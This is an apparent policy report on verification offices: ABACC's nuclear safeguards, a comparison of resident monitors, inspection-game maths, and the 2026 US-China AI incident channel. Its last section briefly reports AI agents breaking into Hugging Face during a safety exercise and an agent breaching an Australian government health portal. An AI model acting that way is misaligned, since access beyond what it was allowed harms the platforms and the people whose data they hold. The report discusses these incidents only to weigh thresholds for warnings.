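expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − shipments

If the factory started the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, received 400 and shipped 350, it should have 1,050 left. If the inspectors find 1,047, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. A small difference is normal, because measurements are never exact and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. ABACC has to judge whether 3 kilograms is more than these causes can explain.

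After a visit, the inspectors write a report, return the equipment and enter their data in ABACC's database. Laboratories in both countries analyse the samples. The section that evaluates the results must report any anomaly to the Secretariat, and the Commission must report anomalies to both governments. The IAEA draws its own conclusion from the visit.

### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

The hardest dispute over access concerned Resende, a plant west of Rio de Janeiro that enriches uranium for power stations. It uses centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Such machines can also make uranium for bombs. When IAEA inspectors visited in early 2004, Brazil had concealed parts of the equipment. The Arms Control Association reports that Brazil claimed its centrifuges were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and said competitors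 could steal the design if inspectors saw it. Brazil offered to let the inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant.

From 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, a plant that makes 4 per cent fuel and leaves waste at 0.3 per cent should produce about 108 kilograms of fuel and 892 of waste. Inspectors who measured the natural uranium, fuel and waste would notice if a large amount were missing, but would miss uranium that had never passed the declared entry point. An operator could feed in a secret cylinder through another pipe, or reconnect the centrifuges to enrich the uranium further. To rule this out, inspectors need to see how the pipes run, even if they never see the centrifuges.

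Brazil's eventual concession fits this reasoning. In October 2004 it let the inspectors view the pipes and valves while other components stayed behind panels, according to the Arms Control Association. IAEA technicians returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the plant's design, a Brazilian official told the Los Angeles Times (*Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*). Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA then accepted an inspection arrangement, ending the dispute. The plant opened in May 2006.

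The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* disputes the explanation about trade secrets and argues that Brazil was more likely hiding where the centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge firm, and the Wisconsin Project cites evidence that he and other experts had helped the Brazilian programme. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumours of a German or Pakistani design, although Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian.

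A foreign design would have been embarrassing, but it would not have meant that Brazil was diverting uranium. The Wisconsin Project's other concern, unaccounted uranium, was more serious for verification. The amount had been fairly small at Brazil's pilot enrichment plant, which had few centrifuges, but could be considerable at Resende. An error of 1 per cent represents ten times as much uranium in a plant that handles ten times as much, so inspectors can rely less on the balance alone at larger plants.

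### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which raises a harder access problem than Resende did. Argentina and Brazil insisted on keeping the right to nuclear propulsion when they gave up nuclear explosions. The Quadripartite Agreement therefore lets a country replace the ordinary safeguards with special procedures while it uses nuclear material for propulsion. The country must agree the procedures with the IAEA, and the ordinary safeguards apply again once the material goes to another use. Brazil asked the IAEA to begin talks on such procedures in 2022. No country had used a clause of this kind before.

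Ordinary accounting depends on inspectors being able to recheck the material. They cannot visit a submarine on patrol, and the navy will want to keep its reactor design and movements secret. Inspectors could measure the fuel before it goes into the reactor and again when it comes out, but the measurements might be years apart. In between, they would have to rely on seals, on checks in port if the navy allowed them, and on Brazil's declarations.

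### Is ABACC too close to the governments it checks?

ABACC's inspectors come from the industries they inspect, and the two governments choose and pay for the people who supervise them. In 2015 the head of Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission sat on ABACC's Commission while ABACC was inspecting several reactors that belonged to the energy commission's institutes. Brazil has since set up a separate nuclear safety authority, which attended ABACC's meeting with the IAEA in November 2026. In March 2024 ABACC's two secretaries accepted an invitation from the Brazilian navy's nuclear director to the launch of a conventional submarine. People whose careers depend on the nuclear industry have a reason to avoid a scandal, though these links do not prove bias.

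Cross-inspection removes much of this problem. An Argentine inspector's career does not depend on the reputation of a Brazilian plant, and Argentina would have more to fear from a Brazilian bomb than almost any other country. But cross-inspection cannot prevent each government from overlooking the other's breaches to avoid a quarrel or to protect its own plants from scrutiny.

The IAEA is the better safeguard against leniency, because its inspectors go on most of the same visits and answer to neither government. At Resende it was the IAEA that pressed for a better view of the centrifuges. But the two agencies share equipment, which limits the IAEA's independence. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024, so a fault in its cameras could mislead both agencies.

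Marzo thinks the IAEA relies on ABACC too little. He complains that the agency has never seriously discussed how to use the findings of regional inspectorates, even though money is short. By his figures, about 37 per cent of the IAEA's spending on safeguards goes to countries that already have a regional inspectorate, either ABACC or its European counterpart, Euratom. Greater reliance on ABACC would save money, but the IAEA has good reason to keep taking its own measurements, because doing less would weaken the outside check that makes ABACC's closeness to the governments acceptable.

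ABACC's record cannot settle the question, because the agency found no violation in 2015 or 2024, as one would expect if neither country was trying to build a bomb. Nobody knows how it would respond if it found one. In April 2004, during the Resende dispute, Brazil's foreign ministry defended the country by citing its compliance with ABACC and IAEA safeguards, which it said nobody had ever doubted, according to Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004).

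Undeclared plants are another weakness. The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives its inspectors wider rights to look for them. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as a political equivalent of the protocol. This made trade easier for Argentina and Brazil but did not give inspectors any new right to enter buildings.

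### What hostile nuclear powers would lack

Argentina and Brazil had been improving relations for 11 years before they created ABACC, and neither had nuclear weapons. Most of the plants its inspectors visit are civilian. Inspectors have had difficulty getting access where it could reveal commercial or military secrets, as at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant and now with the fuel for its nuclear-powered submarine. Two nuclear powers would face this difficulty at almost every site worth inspecting.

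ABACC's use of borrowed inspectors would be especially hard to copy. A specialist from a rival's weapons industry would know what to look for, which would help verification but also make the specialist an ideal spy. Egypt and Israel avoid this problem by using third-party inspectors in Sinai. ABACC's leadership rule would be just as hard to copy, since each government would have to accept an official from its rival as head of the inspectorate every second year.

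## Staffing and attendance compared across the cases

ABACC completes its inspection plans with a pool of about 100 inspectors. The American office at Novouralsk drew on a list of the same size, according to GAO, but its managers planned to leave the office empty almost a quarter of the time. The list also had to supply the teams that visited the other Russian plants, and a two-month posting in a closed city is harder to fill than a short inspection trip.

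In the table, a dash means that no published figure is known.

| Office | Type | Right of access | Staff permitted | Staff recorded | Length of posting | Years open and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western missions in East Germany | Resident presence with a right to travel | Travel without escort outside restricted areas | 63 passes | Six to ten crews on the road at a time | – | 1946–1990, closed at German reunification |
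| Soviet missions in West Germany | Resident presence with a right to travel | Travel without escort outside restricted areas | 63 passes | – | – | 1946–1990, closed at German reunification |
| Votkinsk | Resident presence | Factory exits, perimeter and railcars | 30 | 24 at first, 30 by 1991 | Three weeks to two months for commanders, much longer for some contractors | 1988–2009, treaty expired |
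| Magna | Resident presence | Factory exits, perimeter and vehicles | 30 | 22 at first | About two months for team leaders | 1988–2001, monitoring right expired |
| Novouralsk | Resident presence | Daily entry to the blending plant | 4 | Two to four until 1999, about two in 2005 | Two months | 1996–2012, replaced by visits |
| Portsmouth | Resident presence, perhaps only on paper | Uranium plant | – | None known | – | Opening date unknown, little to monitor after 2001 |
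| Risk reduction centres | Paired offices | None, messages only | Each government decides | Round-the-clock watch, numbers unknown | – | 1988 to the present |
| Colorado warning centre | Joint office | Live American warning data | – | 19 Russian officers | Probably some weeks | 1999–2000, closed as planned |
| Moscow warning centre | Joint office | Warning data from both countries | – | None | – | Agreed in 2000, never opened |
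| Sinai liaison offices | Paired offices with outside inspectors | Inspectors check all four zones | – | Liaison staff unknown, 15 civilian observers in 2006 | One year for American soldiers in the force | 1982 to the present |
| Kaesong | Joint office | None | About 20 officials a side planned | About 10 Northerners, 58 to 72 Southerners with support staff | – | 2018–2020, demolished by North Korea |
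| ABACC | Joint office with inspectors | Nuclear plants in both countries | – | Pool of 100, with 55 called up in 2024 | Short missions | 1992 to the present |

Coverage is higher when measured by days with somebody present than by posts filled. Votkinsk and Magna had inspectors on shift around the clock, although their first teams filled only 24 and 22 of the 30 places. At Novouralsk in 2005 somebody was there 80 per cent of the time, but the monitors used only about 42 per cent of the person-months available to them. They probably missed some days when uranium was flowing, not just plant holidays, because Benton and colleagues scheduled the next year's coverage at only 77 per cent of the plant's operating time.

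At Kaesong, the main problem was that Jon Jong-su, the only person there who could make decisions for the North, had stopped coming before the walkout of March 2019, and neither count would have revealed this. When the office opened, a South Korean speaker promised consultations "24 hours a day and 365 days a year", according to DW. The Korea Post later put the North's usual staff at around ten, about half the number announced, and at four or five after the walkout.

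### How much an empty office matters

Suppose that a breach lasts n days and that an observer on duty has a chance p of noticing it on any one day. The office has staff on a share s of all days, scattered at random. On a given day the chance of noticing the breach is then s × p, and the chance of missing it is 1 − sp. The breach escapes only if the staff miss it n times in a row, so the chance of detecting it is:

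1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ

With p at 5 per cent and a breach of 60 days, an office that always has staff detects the breach about 95 per cent of the time. This falls to 91 per cent at 80 per cent staffing and 45 per cent at 20 per cent staffing. Losing a fifth of the days lowers the chance of detection only slightly because a long breach gives the staff many chances to notice it. Missed days reduce detection proportionally more when the breach is shorter. For a ten-day breach, the three figures are 40, 34 and 10 per cent.

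The formula depends only on the product of s and p. An expert who is present one day in five and has a 5 per cent chance of noticing does as well as a novice who is present every day and has a 1 per cent chance. This lends some support to the practice at Votkinsk of bringing the same commanders back for short turns.

The chance of detecting a breach depends heavily on whether the host knows when the office will be empty. An office staffed on 80 per cent of days is empty for 73 days a year. If those days form one block and the host knows the dates, it can start a 60-day breach when the monitors leave and finish it 13 days before they return, with no chance of detection.

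A single long gap is much less damaging if the host can't foresee it. The figures in the middle column below apply if the breach is equally likely to begin on any day of the year.

| Days with staff | Empty days scattered at random | One empty block, dates unknown to the host | One empty block, dates known to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 292 (80 per cent) | 91% | 83% | 0% |
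| 73 (20 per cent) | 45% | 26% | 0% |

These numbers rest on generous assumptions. The 5 per cent is only an example, since no office has published such a figure. The formula also assumes that the chance of detection each day is independent of the days before, but a breach hidden well enough to escape notice one day will probably escape it the next. It further assumes that the breach happens somewhere the staff can see. For a secret factory in another city, p is zero, so even perfect attendance would not improve the chance of detection. Finally, it assumes that the breach leaves no trace for the monitors to find when they come back.

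The Novouralsk plant was due to dilute 12 tons of weapons uranium in 1999, according to GAO. At an even pace, it would have processed 2.4 tons in 73 days, equivalent to about 96 warheads at the Energy Department's rate of 40 per ton. The ten monitors assigned in 2005 could have covered about ten months of the year in successive pairs. If the two uncovered months had been consecutive, they would have been just long enough for the 60-day breach.

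Nothing suggests that Russia used such a gap, or even that one occurred. The closures described in 1999, over Christmas and for an occasional week at other times, were closer to scattered days than to one block. But the monitors needed Russian visas and clearances, so the Russian authorities were well placed to know their schedule.

### Why unpredictable presence deters more

*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the mathematical theory of inspection games to papers by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963 on monitoring arms control agreements. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who might gain by breaking a rule. According to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues in *Inspection games in arms control* (1996), the ideal inspection scheme makes the inspectee choose to obey, and catching a violation is the next best result.

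A small example shows why predictability matters. In each cell, the first number is the sending party's payoff and the second is the host's. For simplicity, an occupied office is assumed to always detect cheating.

| | Office occupied | Office empty |
|---|---|---|
| Host complies | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Host cheats | −1, −4 | −10, +1 |

The sending party loses 1 by staffing the office and 10 if it misses cheating. The host gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if the monitors catch it. If the host knows that the office is occupied, it complies. The sending party then has a reason to save money by bringing the staff home, but their absence gives the host a reason to cheat, and the sending party then has a reason to send them back. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side has to make its choices unpredictable.

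If the office is occupied with probability x, the host's average payoff from cheating is (1 − x) − 4x, or 1 − 5x, which is negative once x exceeds 20 per cent. The sending party can therefore make cheating unprofitable by staffing the office a little more than one day in five, provided the host cannot predict which days. If the host knows the dates, it can cheat whenever the office is empty and gain every time.

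Under the same payoffs, 73 staffed days a year scattered at random deter the 60-day breach, because the host has a 45 per cent chance of being caught and loses about 1.3 on average by cheating. A schedule of 292 staffed days with one known gap does not deter it, because the host can cheat during the gap and gain 1 for certain.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty were only 1, equal to the host's potential gain, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 per cent, so 45 per cent would no longer be enough. Good attendance is most valuable when violators have little to fear, as under many of these agreements. The Sinai protocol, for example, sets no penalty for failing to correct a violation in time.

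The sending party can make its strategy public. If both sides choose at the same time, the host in the example still cheats 10 per cent of the time, since the sending party would otherwise have no reason to pay for staff. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies the case where the inspector instead commits publicly to a random schedule, an idea Maschler first developed in the 1960s. The host then knows the odds of inspection but not the dates, and it complies as long as the inspector has inspections left.

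That last condition is a weakness of any agreement with a quota of visits, because the host can count them. If the inspector has one visit in three months, the host plans a single violation, and the penalty equals the gain, then by von Stengel's formula the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of one in four. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to one in three in the second month and to certainty in the third. Overall, the visit falls in the last month half the time. The disadvantage of an early visit is that the host can then cheat safely in the remaining months.

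American monitors worked under several annual quotas. They could open eight missile canisters a year at Votkinsk and request four samples a year from the pipes at Novouralsk. If a team had used its whole quota by June, the host would have known that no more of those checks could come that year. A resident office with daily access does not run out of visits, an advantage that a count of staffed days does not measure.

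Random attendance is hard to arrange when staff need visas, flights and housing. The Russians had weeks of notice before visits to the other Russian uranium plants. A resident team can more easily make its checks unpredictable than its attendance. The Americans at Votkinsk chose which missile canister to open, and monitors in the uranium programme put seals on containers picked at random. An office loses much of this advantage if it checks the same things at the same hour, even if it is always staffed.

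### What seals and cameras change

An instrument keeps working while the office is empty. Suppose a detector has a 2 per cent chance each day of revealing the breach, less than half that of the observer in the first example. Over 60 days with nobody in the office, it would raise the chance of detection from zero to about 70 per cent, so the host would gain much less from knowing the monitors' full holiday schedule.

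Monitors who return after 73 days can still tell from a seal whether anyone has opened the container. A longer absence doesn't make a broken seal harder to spot, but it delays the discovery. If 2.4 tons of uranium left the plant in the first week, the monitors would not learn of it for more than two months.

Neither device is much use until the two governments agree on what to do with the results. When American technicians tested the first continuous instruments at Novouralsk in early 1999, the two sides still disagreed about how the Americans could remove or use the data, according to GAO. They also had not agreed on what would happen if the instruments' readings differed from the plant's own records. If the host expects to win such a dispute, it has less reason to worry about what the instruments detect.

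### Why staff stop coming

Inspectors stayed at the missile plants even when they had very little to find, which was an obvious reason to leave. This was true of the Soviets at Magna and, in later years, of the Americans at Votkinsk. Russian monitors at Portsmouth would also have had little to find, but there is no sign that anyone ever worked in their office.

Staffing at Magna and Portsmouth probably differed because Moscow could use its team at Magna as leverage but had little to gain from keeping people at Portsmouth. A reciprocal right to an office seems to keep it staffed only if the government holding that right sees some use for its people there.

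Cost and hardship affect attendance less than one might expect. Conditions at Votkinsk were hard, but monitoring never lapsed for lack of people. Much of the team there came from a contractor that hired people for the job, while Novouralsk relied on specialists from laboratories and agencies who had other work to return to. This difference in hiring may explain more of the difference in attendance than the climate does.

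The Energy Department spent about $44 million on the uranium monitoring in fiscal years 1994 to 1998, and about 35 per cent of it, or $15 million, went on visits to Russia and the Novouralsk office, GAO reports. The department later cut the office's staff, partly to save money, once it had instruments to monitor in their place.

Host obstruction usually limits what staff can do without reducing their attendance, so attendance records can look excellent despite it. During the scanner dispute of March 1990, the Americans at Votkinsk were present every day but could not X-ray the missiles. Mission crews in East Germany went out on the road as usual, but Soviet commanders closed parts of the country to them. The clearest example is the neutral commission in Korea, whose officers have met for decades with almost no access to the North. Obstruction affects attendance directly only when the host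 delays passes or refuses replacements, as the Soviet command did to the American mission in Germany.

Political withdrawal can disrupt staffing and attendance faster than hardship or fatigue. North Korea's staff left Kaesong in one day, on orders. Russia gave up the New START checks in stages. In August 2022 it refused to resume inspections, which had been paused since March 2020. It then put off the commission meeting due that November, and it stopped exchanging data after it suspended the treaty in February 2023. A sending party can budget for better housing, shorten postings and train replacements for tired staff, but it has no remedy of its own when the other government recalls the people it needs to talk to.

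### Which absences damaged confidence

The days when the Novouralsk office was empty did no visible harm, and neither did the silence at Portsmouth, because both governments had other evidence to rely on. The missed meeting of the office heads at Kaesong in October 2018 was also harmless, because the two men had just met elsewhere.

The absences of 2019 were different. The North sometimes gave advance notice, but this did not replace the authority of the missing official. Before one missed meeting in April, it told Seoul that its head could not attend, according to North Korean Economy Watch, and the South's ministry said that the two sides were still discussing necessary matters normally. That September the South's new head, Suh Ho, went to Kaesong to encourage his own officials before the first anniversary. By then the office's purpose had become "vague", according to The Korea Times (2019).

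An absence can do harm even when it is explained. Russia gave its reasons when it suspended New START, but the United States still lost the data Russia had been sending under the treaty. An absence seems to do the most harm when nothing else can supply the measurements or decisions the missing staff provided.

Absences are also easy to misread while they are happening. On the day the North walked out in March 2019, the office's Southern head, Chun Hae-sung, said nobody had noticed anything unusual over the past week, according to The Korea Post. His Northern counterpart had not met him for eight weeks. After the North ignored a morning call on 8 June 2020 and answered in the afternoon, The Asia Business Daily's *Afternoon Inter-Korean Contact Talks Proceed Normally* took the second call as a sign that the North would not go as far as closing the office. North Korea blew up the building eight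 days later. One answered call was weak evidence compared with a decline in senior attendance that had lasted more than a year.

### Do offices last only where relations are already good?

A sceptic could argue that attendance explains nothing and only reflects how well the two governments get on, since governments close their offices when they quarrel.

Most of these arrangements, including the INF Treaty, the uranium purchase and the Kaesong office, began when relations were improving. Argentina and Brazil had been drawing closer for 11 years before they created ABACC. The Kaesong office ended when relations collapsed, and Russia refused to resume New START inspections in the months after it invaded Ukraine.

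Good relations help an office to start, but they don't guarantee that it will be staffed, and an office can sometimes keep going without them. The missions in Germany began as the wartime alliance was breaking up, and they survived shootings and deaths. Russian and American duty officers still exchange launch notices despite the war in Ukraine, and Egypt and Israel have kept the inspectors in Sinai while accusing each other of violations. By contrast, the warning centre in Moscow never opened although both presidents had signed the agreement, and the Portsmouth office apparently stood empty during some of the best years in relations between Washington and Moscow.

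Both governments still wanted something from each of the surviving offices. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a government wanted an office is that it kept it, so the better evidence is what governments did or wrote apart from staying. An American intelligence officer recorded in 1985 that all four powers wanted to keep the German missions, Egypt and Israel together pay more than half the cost of their inspectors, and Russia was earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the uranium. There is less evidence of the host's and visitor's motives for the Soviet inspectors in Utah and the later years at Votkinsk.

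The sceptic could also stretch "good relations" to include any shared wish to avoid war. Then even the Soviet and American commands in 1962 would count as having good relations, and no case could contradict the theory.

Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are not fully independent. Washington and Moscow were on opposite sides in four of them. Their officials applied lessons from one case to the next, and some people worked on more than one. For example, a former chief of the American mission in Germany became the first director of the missile inspectors.

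### Offices that left no records

The best-documented offices are mostly those that opened, lasted and had American staff. Little is public about the Soviet missions in West Germany, and nearly everything known about attendance at Kaesong comes from South Korean sources. North Korea and the United States never opened the liaison offices they planned in 1994, so there are no staff lists to study. A comparison that starts from surviving records will tend to overstate how durable standing offices are.

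The people who ran the offices also wrote much of the record. In 2005 Benton and colleagues described the Novouralsk office as having been staffed "almost continuously" since it opened. The programme's summary for that fiscal year gave a figure of 80 per cent, which means the office was empty for about 73 days. The two statements could both be accurate, but the first alone would not tell a reader about those absences. Counts of meetings can also mislead. NK News' *No director-level meetings held at Kaesong liaison office for eight weeks* dates the last such meeting to 22 February 2019, when the North sent only a stand-in for its head.

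Some of the most useful evidence is secret. GAO states at the outset that its public review of the uranium monitoring is a shorter version of a classified one. The public version omits, among other things, the assessment of whether the monitoring could show that the uranium came from dismantled warheads, the question on which the public evidence was weakest.

The records are even less help in estimating how good the staff were at noticing things. They contain no case in which resident staff caught a host in a large, deliberate breach of an arms agreement. The hosts may have been honest, or the staff may have missed breaches, and the records would look much the same either way. The 5 per cent in the detection formula therefore has to remain an assumption, because there is no set of known breaches to measure it against.

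## The United States and China: earlier offices and the 2026 AI channel

The United States and China had liaison offices in each other's capitals from 1973 to 1979, when they had no diplomatic relations. They have held regular talks about military safety at sea since 1998, with long interruptions. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel for AI, a line for warning each other of dangerous events.

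### The liaison offices of 1973 to 1979

Before 1973, American and Chinese diplomats mostly met in other countries. Their ambassadors held 136 meetings between 1955 and 1970, first in Geneva and later in Warsaw. A permanent office was hard to arrange because the United States still recognised the government on Taiwan, and Beijing would not open an embassy in Washington while Taiwan had one there.

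In February 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and Premier Zhou Enlai got round this by agreeing to open "liaison offices". Both opened that spring, with a few dozen staff at most. David Bruce, a former ambassador to London, Paris and Bonn, led the American office, and Huang Zhen, China's former ambassador in Paris, led the Chinese one. Neither man was formally an ambassador in his new post, but the staff had diplomatic immunity and could send coded messages. Congress passed a law allowing the president to grant the Chinese staff immunity.

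The offices arranged visits, helped companies trade, reported home and delivered messages. Kissinger kept the most important business to himself and often dealt with Huang in Washington, bypassing the Americans in Beijing. George H. W. Bush, who ran the Beijing office in 1974 and 1975, had to work hard just to meet Chinese officials. China also objected to the American Marines who guarded the office because it did not want a foreign military unit on its soil, and the Marines left in 1974.

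The American office was probably most useful in the second half of 1978, when its head, Leonard Woodcock, secretly negotiated full diplomatic relations with Chinese leaders, including Deng Xiaoping. Relations began on 1 January 1979, and the two offices became embassies on 1 March.

The liaison offices verified no arms agreement, because the two countries had none, and their staff had no more right to look around than ordinary diplomats. But they stayed open for almost six years without formal relations. Both governments wanted them, partly because both feared the Soviet Union. Each also had staff in the other's capital, unlike the two Koreas at Kaesong. The precedent is less useful now that both countries have large embassies that can do the same work.

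### Who turned up for the military talks

In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for annual meetings rather than a standing office. Their officers were to discuss how ships and aircraft could avoid dangerous encounters, with working groups meeting between the annual sessions.

Chinese officers did not join a video meeting planned for 14 to 16 December 2020. The American command in the Pacific accused China of failing to honour the agreement. The Chinese navy answered that the Americans had shortened the annual meeting, changed its nature and tried to make China attend before the two sides had agreed on the topics. The absence could have been a boycott or the result of a failed negotiation over the agenda. Officers from the two countries met again a year later.

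The next interruption was plainly political. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime consultations and other military talks. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to resume them, and officers met in Honolulu in April 2024, more than two years after their last session. In February 2023, while the talks were suspended, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call, even though the two ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008.

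Attendance has since recovered. The Chinese and American militaries held the annual meeting and a working group in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to ET Net (2026), a Hong Kong news agency. They reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips two days before the meeting began, but China evidently did not want to retaliate by staying away. However, the two presidents were meeting in Shenzhen that week, which gave both militaries a reason to attend.

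China withheld the 2022 talks to show displeasure, so they were unavailable while Chinese forces were holding large exercises around Taiwan and a collision was more likely than usual. Russia and the United States, by contrast, have kept exchanging launch notices through the war in Ukraine. An AI channel would be more dependable if both governments treated warnings as a routine duty, because neither could then make a political point by staying silent.

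### From Geneva to the dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement and never held a second session. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

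The newsletter AI Safety in China, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. If so, a single meeting had a worthwhile result. But the statement gave neither country a way to check what the other was doing, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years.

Contact resumed when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks.

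The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry described it as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. They and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, talked for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters. The agenda also included tariffs and investment, so the time they spent on AI is unknown.

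The next day Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety events. He expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* ("US Treasury secretary: China and US to continue discussing AI in Shenzhen", 2026).

### Two texts and two names

Xi visited Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry instead announced the dialogue and the channel separately, on 25 and 26 September.

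The United States calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and describes the channel as being for potentially dangerous "SI" incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China Economic Net, a state-run news site, instead describes a "China-US artificial intelligence dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a "communication channel" for AI incidents.

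The difference in names would matter in a written rule about when to send a warning. Read literally, the American term, "super intelligence," covers only systems far more capable than people, while the Chinese term also covers an ordinary chatbot that makes a dangerous mistake. The difference may not matter much in conversation, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

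Such a mistake had just become public in a CNN report of 18 September, which Wang Zhiyuan retells in a commentary for Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What did China and the US actually discuss on AI?", 2026). That spring, intelligence analysts for American special operations forces had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. It produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon would not comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know of the matter.

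Wang suggests that this incident led to the channel, since the New York talks began two days after the CNN report. The timing is weak evidence, because the presidents had agreed to hold an AI dialogue in May. Neither government has publicly connected the two.

### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the plan in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from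 the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him as saying they were still establishing it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio present. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

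Bessent went further on 20 November, telling CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other military action. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

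The cargo ship operation shows how little the understanding might require. People took part at every stage, but most of them believed the chatbot. Even if the troops had boarded the ship, the United States would still have met the standard as Bessent described it.

The presidents' meeting was separate from the next session of the officials' dialogue. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue gets under way", 2026) that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, evidently of November, and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants. No other outlet is known to have given that date, which was the day after American Thanksgiving. By 28 November there was no public confirmation that the session had taken place, and no list of attendees. One day of silence is weak evidence that the officials did not meet, since a video session could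 easily go unannounced for longer.

The United States and China had agreed to create a channel for warnings, with a senior political lead on each side. They had published no criteria for when to use it, no named contacts and no deadline for answering a question. They had announced no permanent staff, and the channel may not yet have had anyone on duty. Neither government had announced a right to inspect anything in the other country, and they had not exchanged offices.

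### Which incidents should trigger a warning?

Specialists interviewed by VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

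The two thresholds give different results for real incidents. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. The table applies each threshold literally to these two incidents, the cargo ship and Chan's hypothetical hospital.

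| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Warning | Probably no warning |
| Agent breaches the Australian portal | No warning, as Australia is a third country | Probably no warning |
| Chatbot error nearly leads troops to board a Chinese ship | No warning | No warning, as the error caused no harm in the end |
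| AI cyberattack shuts down a Chinese hospital | Warning | Warning |

The near-boarding could have started a fight between the two countries' forces, yet neither threshold covers it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, and the near-boarding fits neither category. A rule about near misses would cover it, but the American government would have to admit to China that it had almost boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. Governments will be reluctant to send the most embarrassing warnings, and if the channel has no inspections, the other side may never learn of the incident.

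A warning would also have come too late to prevent the boarding, because nobody involved knew of the error until the senior analyst reread the report. An American officer could have used a line to Beijing to ask what the ship was carrying, but China's denial would have proved little to someone who already suspected smuggling.

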